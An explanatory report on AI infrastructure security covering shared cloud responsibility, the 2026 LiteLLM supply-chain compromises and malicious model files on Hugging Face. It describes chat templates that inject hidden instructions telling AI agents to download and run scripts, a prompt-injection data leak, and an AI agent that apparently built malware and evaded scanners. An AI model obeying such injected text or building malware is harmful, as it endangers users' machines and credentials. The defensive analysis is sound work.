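# How security defences must change as AI moves to rented hardware, hosted models and third-party components

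## Who defends what when AI runs on other people's machines

An AI system such as a chatbot consists of a trained model, the software that runs it, and the machines underneath. Securing it means keeping outsiders from copying the model, reading what users type, tampering with the answers or taking over the machines. Organisations used to run such systems mostly on computers they owned, and one security team could inspect everything. Many now rent the computers, send their users' questions to a model that another company runs, and build the rest from software and data that strangers have published. The security team is still responsible to users for the system's security, but it can no longer inspect much of what the system depends on.

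### What the owner no longer controls

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company that offers a hosted model keeps the weights to itself and lets customers send prompts and receive answers over a network. Customers do not choose the machines that process their prompts, and they can do little to check who can read the text or how long the provider keeps it. The provider also takes a risk, because it lets strangers query its most valuable asset, the model.

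Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), expensive chips that carry out many calculations at once. A GPU cloud is a company that rents out GPUs for AI work, and newer specialised ones are also called neoclouds. Each customer is a tenant, and tenants often share machines, a network or management software. Tenant isolation is the set of measures that stop one tenant from seeing or affecting another. A firm that rents GPUs does not know who the other tenants are and cannot fix weak isolation itself. Hosted models often run on shared hardware too. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes providers serving thousands of tenants at once and lists prompts leaking from one tenant to another among the risks.

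AI systems also depend on components made by other people. Some are dependencies, the third-party software that a program needs in order to run, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own. Others are datasets and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The firm chooses which components to use, but even if it owns its machines, it has no control over who may publish the next version or how carefully that person guards the publishing account.

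### From one server to a cluster

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. Its operating system manages how programs share memory, files and hardware. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can control everything else on the machine. An inference server, despite the name, is a program that loads a model and answers requests to it.

Few cloud customers need a whole machine, so providers divide machines up. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them separate. A container is a packaged program that runs separately from others but shares the host machine's kernel. Docker, which makes container software, says in *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications* that containers typically take up tens of megabytes, while virtual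 machines take up tens of gigabytes.

This saving weakens security because all containers on a machine depend on the same kernel to separate them. An intruder who finds a flaw in that kernel may escape from one container and reach the rest. An intruder who takes over a virtual machine's kernel controls only that machine's copy and still has to get past the hypervisor. O'Reilly's *Working with Docker Containers*, a chapter from a technical manual, gives this as the reason virtual machines isolate more strongly.

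AI work usually needs many machines. Engineers group these machines, called nodes, into a cluster that they manage as one, most often with the software Kubernetes. *Cluster Architecture*, a page in the Kubernetes documentation, explains that the nodes run the containers while the control plane makes decisions for the whole cluster, such as which node gets which job. More generally, a control plane is the part of a cluster or cloud that controls what runs where and who may do what. An intruder who can give orders to the control plane may be able to start programs on every node, whereas an intruder on a single node has only that machine.

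An attacker usually needs credentials to get from the one position to the other. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity, even from someone who has stolen it. Programs use credentials too. A chatbot, for example, needs one to open the customer database and another to call a hosted model. Intruders collect any credentials they find on the first compromised machine and try them on others, which security engineers call lateral movement.

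A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, which helps both defenders and attackers find weaknesses. The catalogue is growing fast. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026), a count kept by a security vendor, lists 10,536 new entries for August 2026, against 3,629 for August 2025. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) had raised its projection for August 2026 from 3,750 to 5,499, still far below SOCRadar's count. Most entries concern software that a given firm does not use, but someone still has to work out which ones concern software it does use.

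Because any single barrier may have such a flaw, engineers use defence in layers, placing several barriers so that an attacker who beats one meets another. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards institute, lists six levels for containers: the image (the package of files from which a container starts), the registry that stores images, the orchestrator (software such as Kubernetes), the container itself, the host's operating system and the hardware. If a harmful image gets through the registry's checks, the host's operating system can still stop the container from loading code into the kernel or restarting the machine. On a rented cluster, these six levels belong to at least two companies.

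### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers divide security work between themselves and their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. Microsoft tells customers that a firm with its own data centre owns the whole stack. In the cloud, the provider takes over the lower part. The best-known wording, in the *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes the provider responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. A customer who rents a virtual machine from AWS therefore installs the security updates for its operating system, while AWS updates the hypervisor and everything below it.

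The division of security responsibilities depends on what the customer buys. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and runs nearly everything on them. Platform as a service provides a ready environment for building applications, and many hosted models are sold this way. Software as a service is a finished product such as ChatGPT. The provider takes on more responsibility in that order, but never all of it. Under every arrangement, Microsoft makes customers responsible for their data, their accounts, the devices they connect with and the rules on who may have access.

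Moving work to a provider can improve security. Microsoft argues that firms with their own data centres often leave jobs undone because they lack the staff to cover the whole stack, and that handing routine jobs to a provider frees people for the rest. Microsoft sells this service, but its argument is sound for a small firm that would otherwise have nobody to update a hypervisor.

The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) warns that customers often believe the provider protects more than it does, and so leave necessary work undone. Cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions automatically, without review by the provider's staff, so a setting that opens a database to the internet takes effect like any other. The NSA adds that providers are not responsible for noticing when someone exploits a customer's mistake. It also says that customers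 usually cannot test the provider's infrastructure themselves and have to rely on outside assessors' reports.

Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration, meaning unsafe settings. Providers have an interest in that explanation, and the industry report Google cites for it only ranks misconfiguration third on a list, which is a weaker claim than "most". Google also admits, less conveniently for itself, that the duties of provider and customer are hard to define when handling incidents, and that many investigations need both parties.

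### One chatbot, run three ways

A firm that wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions can run an open-weight model on its own servers, run the same model on rented GPUs, or write only the chatbot program and send each question to a hosted model. The table shows who defends each layer on the path from a question to an answer.

| Layer | Own servers | Rented GPUs | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
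| Building | Firm | GPU cloud | Model provider |
| Hardware | Firm | GPU cloud | Model provider |
| Hypervisor | Firm, if it uses one | GPU cloud, if it uses one | Model provider |
| Operating system | Firm | Firm on a virtual machine; both on a managed node | Model provider |
| Inference server | Firm | Firm | Model provider |
| Weights | Firm | Firm | Model provider |
| Prompts | Firm | Firm | Firm and model provider |
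| User accounts | Firm | Firm | Firm |

Several cells simplify how responsibility is divided. Responsibility for the operating system on rented GPUs depends on whether the tenant rents virtual servers or a managed cluster. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of CoreWeave, a specialised GPU cloud, leaves the operating system on virtual servers to the client. On the nodes of a managed cluster, CoreWeave maintains the operating system and the GPU drivers, and its responsibility ends at providing a healthy, working node. However, under the terms it revised on 3 December 2026, nodes that are already running receive a new version only after the tenant has queued a restart, so they stay vulnerable until then even if CoreWeave has finished a security fix.

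The hypervisor row may be empty, because some workloads run without a hypervisor. CoreWeave also runs containers directly on the physical machine, with networking and security functions on separate network cards. In that setup, the provider still has to keep tenants apart by other means.

The firm decides who may read the weights and prompts it stores on rented GPUs and which programs may open them, but the GPU cloud provider operates the machine that holds them in memory. Unless special hardware protects that memory, the firm is trusting the provider not to read it.

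In the last column, "model provider" may stand for several companies, since a provider can rent machines from a cloud and divide their defence with it, as in the middle column. The firm or its cloud still defends the machine that runs the chatbot program. The split for prompts follows the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. On a platform service, the customer is responsible for what users type and for the standing instructions it gives the model. The model provider is responsible for the safety instructions built into the model, and both are responsible for documents that the system fetches to help with an answer.

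The chatbot firm may have business customers of its own. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for GPU clouds that use NVIDIA's designs, therefore divides security duties among three parties: an operator, a tenant who develops the application, and an end user who is responsible for logins and the data the application handles.

CoSAI describes a failure that spans several layers. An attacker types text that the chatbot's model treats as an instruction (prompt injection), and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for how susceptible the model is to such text and for documenting the weakness. The platform provider is responsible for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer should have checked inputs and kept the chatbot from accessing records it did not need, and the organisation that deployed it should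 have decided which records those were and prepared a response. CoSAI expects that without this division of responsibility, the model provider would blame the configuration, the cloud provider would blame the tenant, and the developers would blame the model. A firm that builds and deploys its own chatbot on its own servers has all of these responsibilities except the model provider's.

CoSAI proposes that each component should have exactly one accountable party. This rule is hard to apply, and CoSAI's own summary table marks many layers of a platform service as "shared". The node that waits for a restart illustrates the difficulty, because each company has a clear task but neither can make the machine safe alone.

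### Why the number of components matters

Every component brings some chance of compromise, and small chances add up. Suppose a system has n components and attackers compromise each one with probability p in a given year, independently of the others. A single component gets through the year untouched with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

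1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a firm uses 200 components and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The 0.1% is an illustrative assumption, since nobody has measured the rate for a typical AI package. At the same rate, the chance is about 2% with 20 components and 63% with 1,000. When the total chance is small, it roughly equals the number of components times the chance for each, so dropping half the components reduces it about as much as making every one twice as safe, and is usually cheaper.

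Real components are not independent. One volunteer may maintain a dozen packages, hundreds of projects may use the same tool to build and publish their releases, and a single credential may give access to many machines. If the 200 components came from ten maintainers with 20 each, and an attacker could get in only by taking over a maintainer's account, again with a 0.1% chance per account each year, each component would be as risky as before. The chance of at least one compromise a year would fall from 18% to 1%, because there would be only ten accounts to attack, but each compromise would affect 20 components at once. The firm would still lose an average of 0.2 components a year, but in rarer and larger incidents.

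If each of the 200 components has a total risk of compromise of 0.1% a year, the chance that at least one is compromised ranges from 0.1%, if all are compromised together, to 20%, if no two are ever compromised in the same year. Assuming that compromises are independent gives 18%, near the top of that range, so this estimate tends to overstate how often something goes wrong, and it is a poor guide to how bad things get.

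Assessing components one at a time can also miss risk altogether, because assessors tend to leave out what the components depend on. Suppose all 200 share a build tool with its own 1% yearly chance of compromise. The chance of at least one compromise rises only from 18% to 19%, but the chance of losing all 200 in the same year rises from practically zero to 1%.

Layered defences are weaker when the layers share a point of failure. Two barriers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but if the same administrator's password opens both, one theft defeats both. A cloud provider is also a component that its tenants share, so one fix by the provider can protect thousands of them, and one mistake can expose them all.

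### Three questions for each case

The attacks and experiments of 2025 and 2026 involve very different weaknesses, from a stolen publishing account to a leak between two customers sharing one chip, but asking the same three questions about each makes them comparable.

The boundary that fails or holds in an attack may be between a container and its host, between two tenants, between a downloaded file and the program that opens it, or between a hosted model and the public. The damage could often have been stopped somewhere other than where the intruder got in.

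A party can defend a system only if it can see the problem and has the access and authority to fix it. A contract may assign responsibility to a party that cannot do this. For example, a tenant cannot repair a provider's hypervisor, whatever the contract says about the tenant's data.

Some defences, such as a safer default in a program that everyone installs, take about as much work for ten thousand machines as for ten. Others add work for each machine to restart, each supplier whose releases need checking or each customer whose traffic needs watching. These can work well in a trial and still become too much for a growing firm to keep up.

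## A poisoned software release: LiteLLM in 2026

A firm that uses hosted models from several companies must handle several request formats, bills and sets of credentials. LiteLLM is an open-source program that hides these differences. According to *Three's a Crowd* (2026), a report by the cloud security company Wiz, it converts requests for more than 100 models into OpenAI's format. Programmers can build it into their own software or run it as a gateway, a server that takes requests from all the firm's applications and passes each one to the right model. The company that maintains the program is also called LiteLLM.

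A gateway has to identify the firm to every model provider, so it holds the firm's keys for all of them. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary on a programmers' forum, points out that LiteLLM's gateway collects these keys in one database, so an intruder on that server gets them all. This arrangement keeps the providers' keys out of applications and lets the firm set budgets and replace a key in one place. But gateways may also hold cloud permissions and connections to internal systems, as eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes, so a thief who breaks into one can get more than most other programs would give.

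LiteLLM is also very common. In March 2026 Wiz found it in 36% of the cloud environments in its data. An attacker published a malicious version in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports a Wiz figure of about 49,000 downloads of that version, or roughly 470 for every minute it was available. The number of victims must be smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

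### From a forgotten key to a malicious release

LiteLLM's developers keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code in repositories and review each other's changes. An automated release pipeline turns the code into a package and publishes it on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. The pipeline also publishes container images.

On 27 May 2026 someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file into a public repository by mistake. It contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), staff soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked on 10 October,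 136 days after the leak, when an attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform.

The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could file their proposals. Filing proposals needs very few permissions, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits. The attacker could now read and change every repository. GitHub normally makes owners confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when the action is taken with this type of token.

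The same evening, the attacker ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more credentials, including two engineers' tokens, and deleted the job records minutes later, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Nobody raised an alarm for 11 days. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, described the jobs only after the malicious release had been published and taken down.

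LiteLLM keeps its release pipeline in a separate repository with strict rules on who may approve changes. The attacker first tried to get a change through those rules and failed. They then used the owner's token to switch the rules off, and pointed the pipeline at "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine repository, "BerriAI/litellm", which has no hyphen.

Publishing a release still required approval, normally from a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI on 21 October.

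Singh (2026) analysed the package the same day in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The package collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, secrets from build systems and the provider keys in the gateway's database. It also opened a backdoor that fetched new code from the attacker every hour. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, so firms that had installed LiteLLM but never used it were also exposed.

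| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 11:39 | Malicious package appears on PyPI | – |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear | 7 minutes |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security firm Upwind reports the attack | 27 minutes |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it | About 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package | 1 hour 44 minutes |
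| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images | 2 hours 41 minutes |

The container images were available for just over two and a half hours. It was before dawn in California, and Jensen and Wang explain that the company first had to wake the people with access to the image registry. On PyPI, about half of the exposure came after the first outside report but before LiteLLM's staff heard of the problem. If they had heard at 12:06 and acted as quickly as they later did, the package would have been available for about 50 minutes instead of 104.

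Removing the package did not recover the data it had stolen. Martin reports that the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins within about four and a half hours of the package's publication, to see which AI models those logins could access. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. As of 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but the victims of LiteLLM's earlier compromise only became known months later.

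### The March compromise

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner. A group known as TeamPCP hijacked Trivy's release process and published a poisoned version on 19 March 2026. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how researchers traced the attack from Trivy to LiteLLM's build pipeline. PyPI's security team later reported that the attackers had stolen a PyPI token through the Trivy compromise. On 24 March they used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The group was probably not targeting LiteLLM in particular, since Trend Micro describes a campaign across several software registries that did not specifically target AI infrastructure.

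Accounts of how long the packages were available are hard to reconcile. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives 10:39 UTC for the first upload and "about 40 minutes" until PyPI quarantined the packages. Integrity360 (2026) dates the discovery to 11:48, when the malware started so many copies of itself that it crashed a machine at the research company FutureSearch. That is 69 minutes after the first upload, so both accounts can be right only if PyPI had already acted on someone else's warning.

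The wider damage became public in August, when the security company CloudSEK reported on the stolen data. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the damage reached more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. Corgea (2026) cautions that some organisations on the list may not have installed LiteLLM, and that the data do not show that attackers used every credential. The figures probably describe TeamPCP's whole campaign better than the LiteLLM attack alone. Australian police have since charged two alleged members of the group.

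LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline within a week. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) lists isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, publishing without stored passwords, and container image labels that nobody can move after release. These measures addressed the March attack, in which the intruders used a stolen token to bypass the pipeline, but in October the attacker took over the pipeline itself.

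In October, the boundary between an experimental tool and the account that owned all of the company's code failed. One token could override every security control in the attacker's way, so the controls were not independent. LiteLLM had written in its first incident post, published during the investigation, that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". Users had their own boundary between PyPI and their machines, but Python's standard installer fetches the newest version by default.

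### What each defence would have done

| Defence | March | October | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning exact versions | Works unless the firm updates during the exposure | Works unless the firm updates during the exposure | User |
| Waiting some days before installing | Works | Works | User |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Works if the token expires before 24 March | Works | Maintainer |
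| Publishing without stored passwords | Works | Fails | Maintainer |
| Two-person approval | Fails, because the attackers bypassed the pipeline | Fails | Maintainer |
| Provenance record | Works if users insist on one | Works only if it names the source code and someone checks | Maintainer supplies it; user or PyPI checks it |

A firm that pins its dependencies tells the installer to accept only one exact version of each. It can also add a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so that the installer rejects a file whose contents have changed. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide that Mozilla.ai published after the March attack, recommends both. Pinning version 1.106.2 would have protected a firm from the 21 October attack even without a hash, because in both attacks the intruders published new versions and left the old ones unchanged. Hashes protect against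 an attacker who replaces the file behind an existing version.

Container images need the same care. LiteLLM's images carry labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", which the company moves to newer images as it publishes releases. On 21 October, both labels pointed to the malicious image. A cluster that restarts a crashed container may download the image again, so a firm could have received the malware without anyone deciding to update. The fixed release labels that LiteLLM had introduced in the spring did not prevent this, because 1.107.0 was a new release with a new label.

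Pins must also cover the dependencies of dependencies, and somebody has to keep them current. LiteLLM moved through 25 numbered series in 30 weeks, from version 1.82 in late March to 1.107 in October. A firm that updated each of 200 dependencies once a month would have 2,400 updates a year to review. Most firms would let a program do it, and a program that updated LiteLLM's pin at noon on 21 October would have recorded the hash of the malicious file and then installed that exact file everywhere. The Mozilla.ai guide says that some of its measures do not scale to hundreds of dependencies.

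A firm can set its installer to ignore any version released less than, say, seven days ago. One setting covers all of the firm's dependencies, and even a one-day wait would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases.

One objection to waiting is that it works only if somebody else installs or examines the release sooner. FutureSearch discovered the March malware because it had installed the infected release, and if everyone had waited a week, the discovery would have come a week later. The October case is more encouraging, because a security researcher reported the release within 27 minutes and Singh's analysis followed the same day. Specialists evidently watch new versions of a package as popular as LiteLLM. They may not watch an obscure package, and attackers who expect a delay can write malware that does nothing for the first two weeks.

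Waiting also delays security fixes. On 14 October, a week before the malicious release, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that LiteLLM users should patch immediately. If a fix had been published that day, a firm with a strict seven-day rule would not have received it until 21 October. A sensible policy is therefore to wait by default and let a person make exceptions for urgent fixes, although these exceptions are becoming more frequent as the number of vulnerabilities grows. LiteLLM has since opened a private registry, where it distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them (LiteLLM's security blog, 2026). This gives firms that use the registry time to test a fix before attackers can study it.

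**Narrow and short-lived tokens.** Revoking the master key in May would have closed the attacker's route. Automatic expiry would have done the same without anyone having to remember to revoke the key. With a 90-day limit, the key would have stopped working on 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. Even if the master key had still worked, an attacker who found only a token for filing proposals could have done little else with it. The approval rules on the release repository had already stopped one attempt to change the pipeline.

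This defence would have taken the least work of all those LiteLLM lacked in October, but the work grows with the number of tokens, and every experimental tool adds a few. LiteLLM found exposed keys but missed one. After the attack, it removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for every internal system and vendor.

Users can limit what their own tokens allow, though not what LiteLLM's allow. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the malicious version to replace every password and key that the machine could reach. That list is short for a gateway whose model keys have spending limits and whose cloud permissions only let it call models, but much longer for one on a developer's laptop with passwords saved in the browser.

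**Publishing without stored passwords.** PyPI's Trusted Publishing method accepts releases from a pipeline named in advance. The pipeline proves its identity with a credential that expires within minutes, so the maintainer stores no PyPI token. Had LiteLLM used this method in March, the poisoned scanner would have found no PyPI token to steal. The Mozilla.ai guide claimed that it "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which is true of stolen publishing tokens. Such tokens are a common enough problem that Willison (2026) also attributes the compromise of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, to a leaked token, a week after LiteLLM's March compromise. But Trusted Publishing did not stop the October release, which PyPI accepted because LiteLLM's genuine pipeline had built it from tampered source code.

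**Two-person approval.** The relaxed rule required approval from two accounts, and the attacker had two, so no second person was needed. The usual rule was stronger because it tied approval to a device in the office, which a remote intruder cannot copy. Jensen and Wang doubt that the usual rule would have changed the outcome, since the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave less conspicuous traces in the logs. If they are right, the attack would have been possible even if the company had not relaxed the rule, though it would have been easier to notice. An approval rule can stop someone with an owner's powers only if the owner cannot switch it off, for example because PyPI enforces it.

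### What a provenance record would have shown

A signature on a package shows who or what produced it. LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware (LiteLLM, 2026), so checking the signature would have given users no reason to suspect it.

A provenance record can also name the repository the source code came from, which in this case would have been "Berri-AI/litellm". A person might overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that compares the name with the expected one would catch it. The record would have to come from a system outside the attacker's control, since anyone who can rewrite a pipeline can make it write false records. GitHub, which runs the jobs, could supply such a record.

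Even without such a record, anyone could have compared the package with LiteLLM's public code, and Singh did. The public label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. The package matched a later state of the code except for five edited files and an added folder, and the line that pulled in the malware was not in the public history. But four of the five edits were harmless, and LiteLLM's legitimate releases also contained them. An automatic alarm for any difference between package and source would therefore have gone off for legitimate releases too, and users would soon have learned to ignore it. LiteLLM could make the alarm useful by publishing packages that match the public code exactly.

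A much simpler check would have caught the malicious versions in March. Willison noticed that they had no matching release on GitHub, because the attackers had uploaded them straight to PyPI. In October the public code did have a label for version 1.107.0, so only inspecting the contents could reveal the problem.

PyPI is better placed to make this comparison than thousands of users each repeating it, because every package passes through PyPI and rejecting a release there protects everyone who installs from it. Security firms can also check packages for many customers, but their warnings come after publication.

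LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and since 15 November it has signed container images without a stored key, which leaves one less secret for an intruder to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for checking an image, which now test whether it came from the release pipeline in LiteLLM's release repository. The malicious images of 21 October also came from a pipeline in that repository, after the attacker had changed where the pipeline fetched its code.

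## Malicious model files on public repositories

Malicious model files threaten the boundary between a downloaded file and the program that opens it. Some model files contain only data, but other formats can make the computer run code when someone opens the file, and most models come with scripts and settings that change what the surrounding programs do. Programmers who install LiteLLM know that they are installing software, whereas people who download a model often think of it as data.

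Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a repository of model files. It had about 2.1 million model repositories in January 2026 and 3,273,389 public ones on 26 November. That is too many for staff to check by hand, so the site relies on automatic scanners and users' caution.

### How a downloaded model can run code

PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, saves them in pickle, a common Python format for storing objects. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the object, and a step can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker can therefore add a step that starts a program as soon as someone loads the model. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded files by default with the "weights_only" setting, which accepts only arrays of numbers and a few basic types. The user then has to get the code that defines the model's structure separately.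 Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the risk simply moves to that code if it also comes from a stranger.

Hugging Face's Transformers library can run common model designs, but the publisher of an unusual one has to supply Python files with the weights. The library runs those files only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code", which gives them the same powers as any other program the user starts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, looked for such files on five model-sharing sites. They found them in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%), in 3 to 5% of repositories on two other large sites, and in every model on two small ones. They also read 612 developer discussions and found that many users thought the setting only let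 the library read a model's description.

GGUF is the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains the weights and a chat template, a short program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives, for example by marking which words came from the user. Templates are written in Jinja, a language for filling in text. A template that broke out of Jinja could run any code, but the security company JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file allowed this. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, was in the llama-cpp-python library and was fixed in version 0.2.72.

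A chat template can do harm without escaping its sandbox. It can add an instruction to the conversation that never appears on the user's screen but that the model processes with the rest of the text.

| Part of the download | What an attacker can do with it | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights saved with pickle | Run code on loading | PyTorch's restricted loading |
| Publisher's Python files | Run code on loading | Off unless the user allows it |
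| Chat template | Add hidden instructions | None; restricted Jinja only stops code |
| Space after the weights in a GGUF file | Store a program for something else to start | None in common loaders |
| Setup script | Anything the user's account can do | None once the user runs it |

### What safetensors fixes and what it leaves open

The Safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and a description of their sizes. Its loader does not rebuild Python objects, so a file cannot make it call a function. The loader also rejects any file that the declared arrays do not fill exactly, so a program cannot be added at the end.

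The safetensors format protects only the weights file. A repository with safetensors weights can still contain Python files that need "trust_remote_code", a chat template in a separate file, or a setup script. The weights can also be harmful if someone has trained the model to misbehave when it reads a certain phrase. EvilModel, a 2021 experiment, hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, though such malware does nothing until another program extracts it.

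Some developers have tried to make a safe format that stores a whole model, not just its weights. Digregorio and colleagues examined two of these, from the toolkits Keras and Skops, and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model file run any code. Files in both formats name Python functions for the toolkit to call, so their safety depends on how well the toolkit checks those names. The names are stored in JSON, a plain text data format that many programmers assume is harmless. In Keras, a file could present an ordinary system function as a layer of the model. After Keras limited files to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own, the researchers got around the list by using Keras's own functions to turn off its safe mode.

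They also found that Keras ignored its "safe_mode" setting without warning when it loaded an older file type. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability and told them that safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed it anyway.

The name "safe mode" matters because people believe it. In a survey by the same researchers, 53 practitioners rated how comfortable they felt loading a shared Keras model. The average rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and partly recruited through social media, but a change of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Safetensors deserves more confidence than Keras's safe mode did, because its files can express so little that they give an attacker few options.

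### Attacks in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that impersonated OpenAI. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

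The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly" inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore stronger evidence that popularity is easy to fake than that many people ran the script. A safer weights format would have made no difference, because the malware was in the script.

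JFrog found a more experimental attack on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog is highly confident an AI agent built, uploaded and tested a series of fake models that steal credentials. The first model combined custom Python files, pickle files and a template meant to break out of Jinja. The current defaults of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle and template attacks, although some inference servers render templates without that protection.

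Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the agent used the same account to publish another model that avoided the scanners. This one had no weights and no pickle file for a pickle scanner to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The attack still failed. JFrog found no victims, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day.

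Malspark, a small open-source security project, ran the November scan of all 3,273,389 repositories. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious repositories, published by two accounts and downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five contained GGUF files.

An account called Mir2k was responsible for two of the five. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon. The other two contained a Windows remote-control program hidden after the model weights, where loaders never read. Their chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into Windows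 would extract and start the hidden program.

The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The attack works only if the agent can run commands on the machine.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. As Düzgün also notes, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Of those downloads, 1,946 were of Mir2k's files, and some users downloaded them before the templates changed, so they have the hidden program but nothing that would start it. Even with the final versions, loading the model doesn't infect anyone unless a person or an agent runs the command.

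Because of the delay between upload and attack, a scanner that checked templates only when they first arrived would have passed Mir2k's, so a repository has to scan every change. Removing a file from one site can also leave copies on others. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files that day on Ollama, another site that hosts models for download, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file by its hash, without downloading the model. Sites that shared the hashes of known malicious files could do the same automatically, although changing a single byte would give a file a new hash.

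### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a scanner catches all five malicious repositories and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On Hugging Face it would raise 5 correct alarms and about 3,270 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 650 would be real. In general, if a share p of repositories is malicious, the scanner catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are real is

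p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Here p is about 1.5 in a million, and d is already 1, so it cannot be improved. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in a million.

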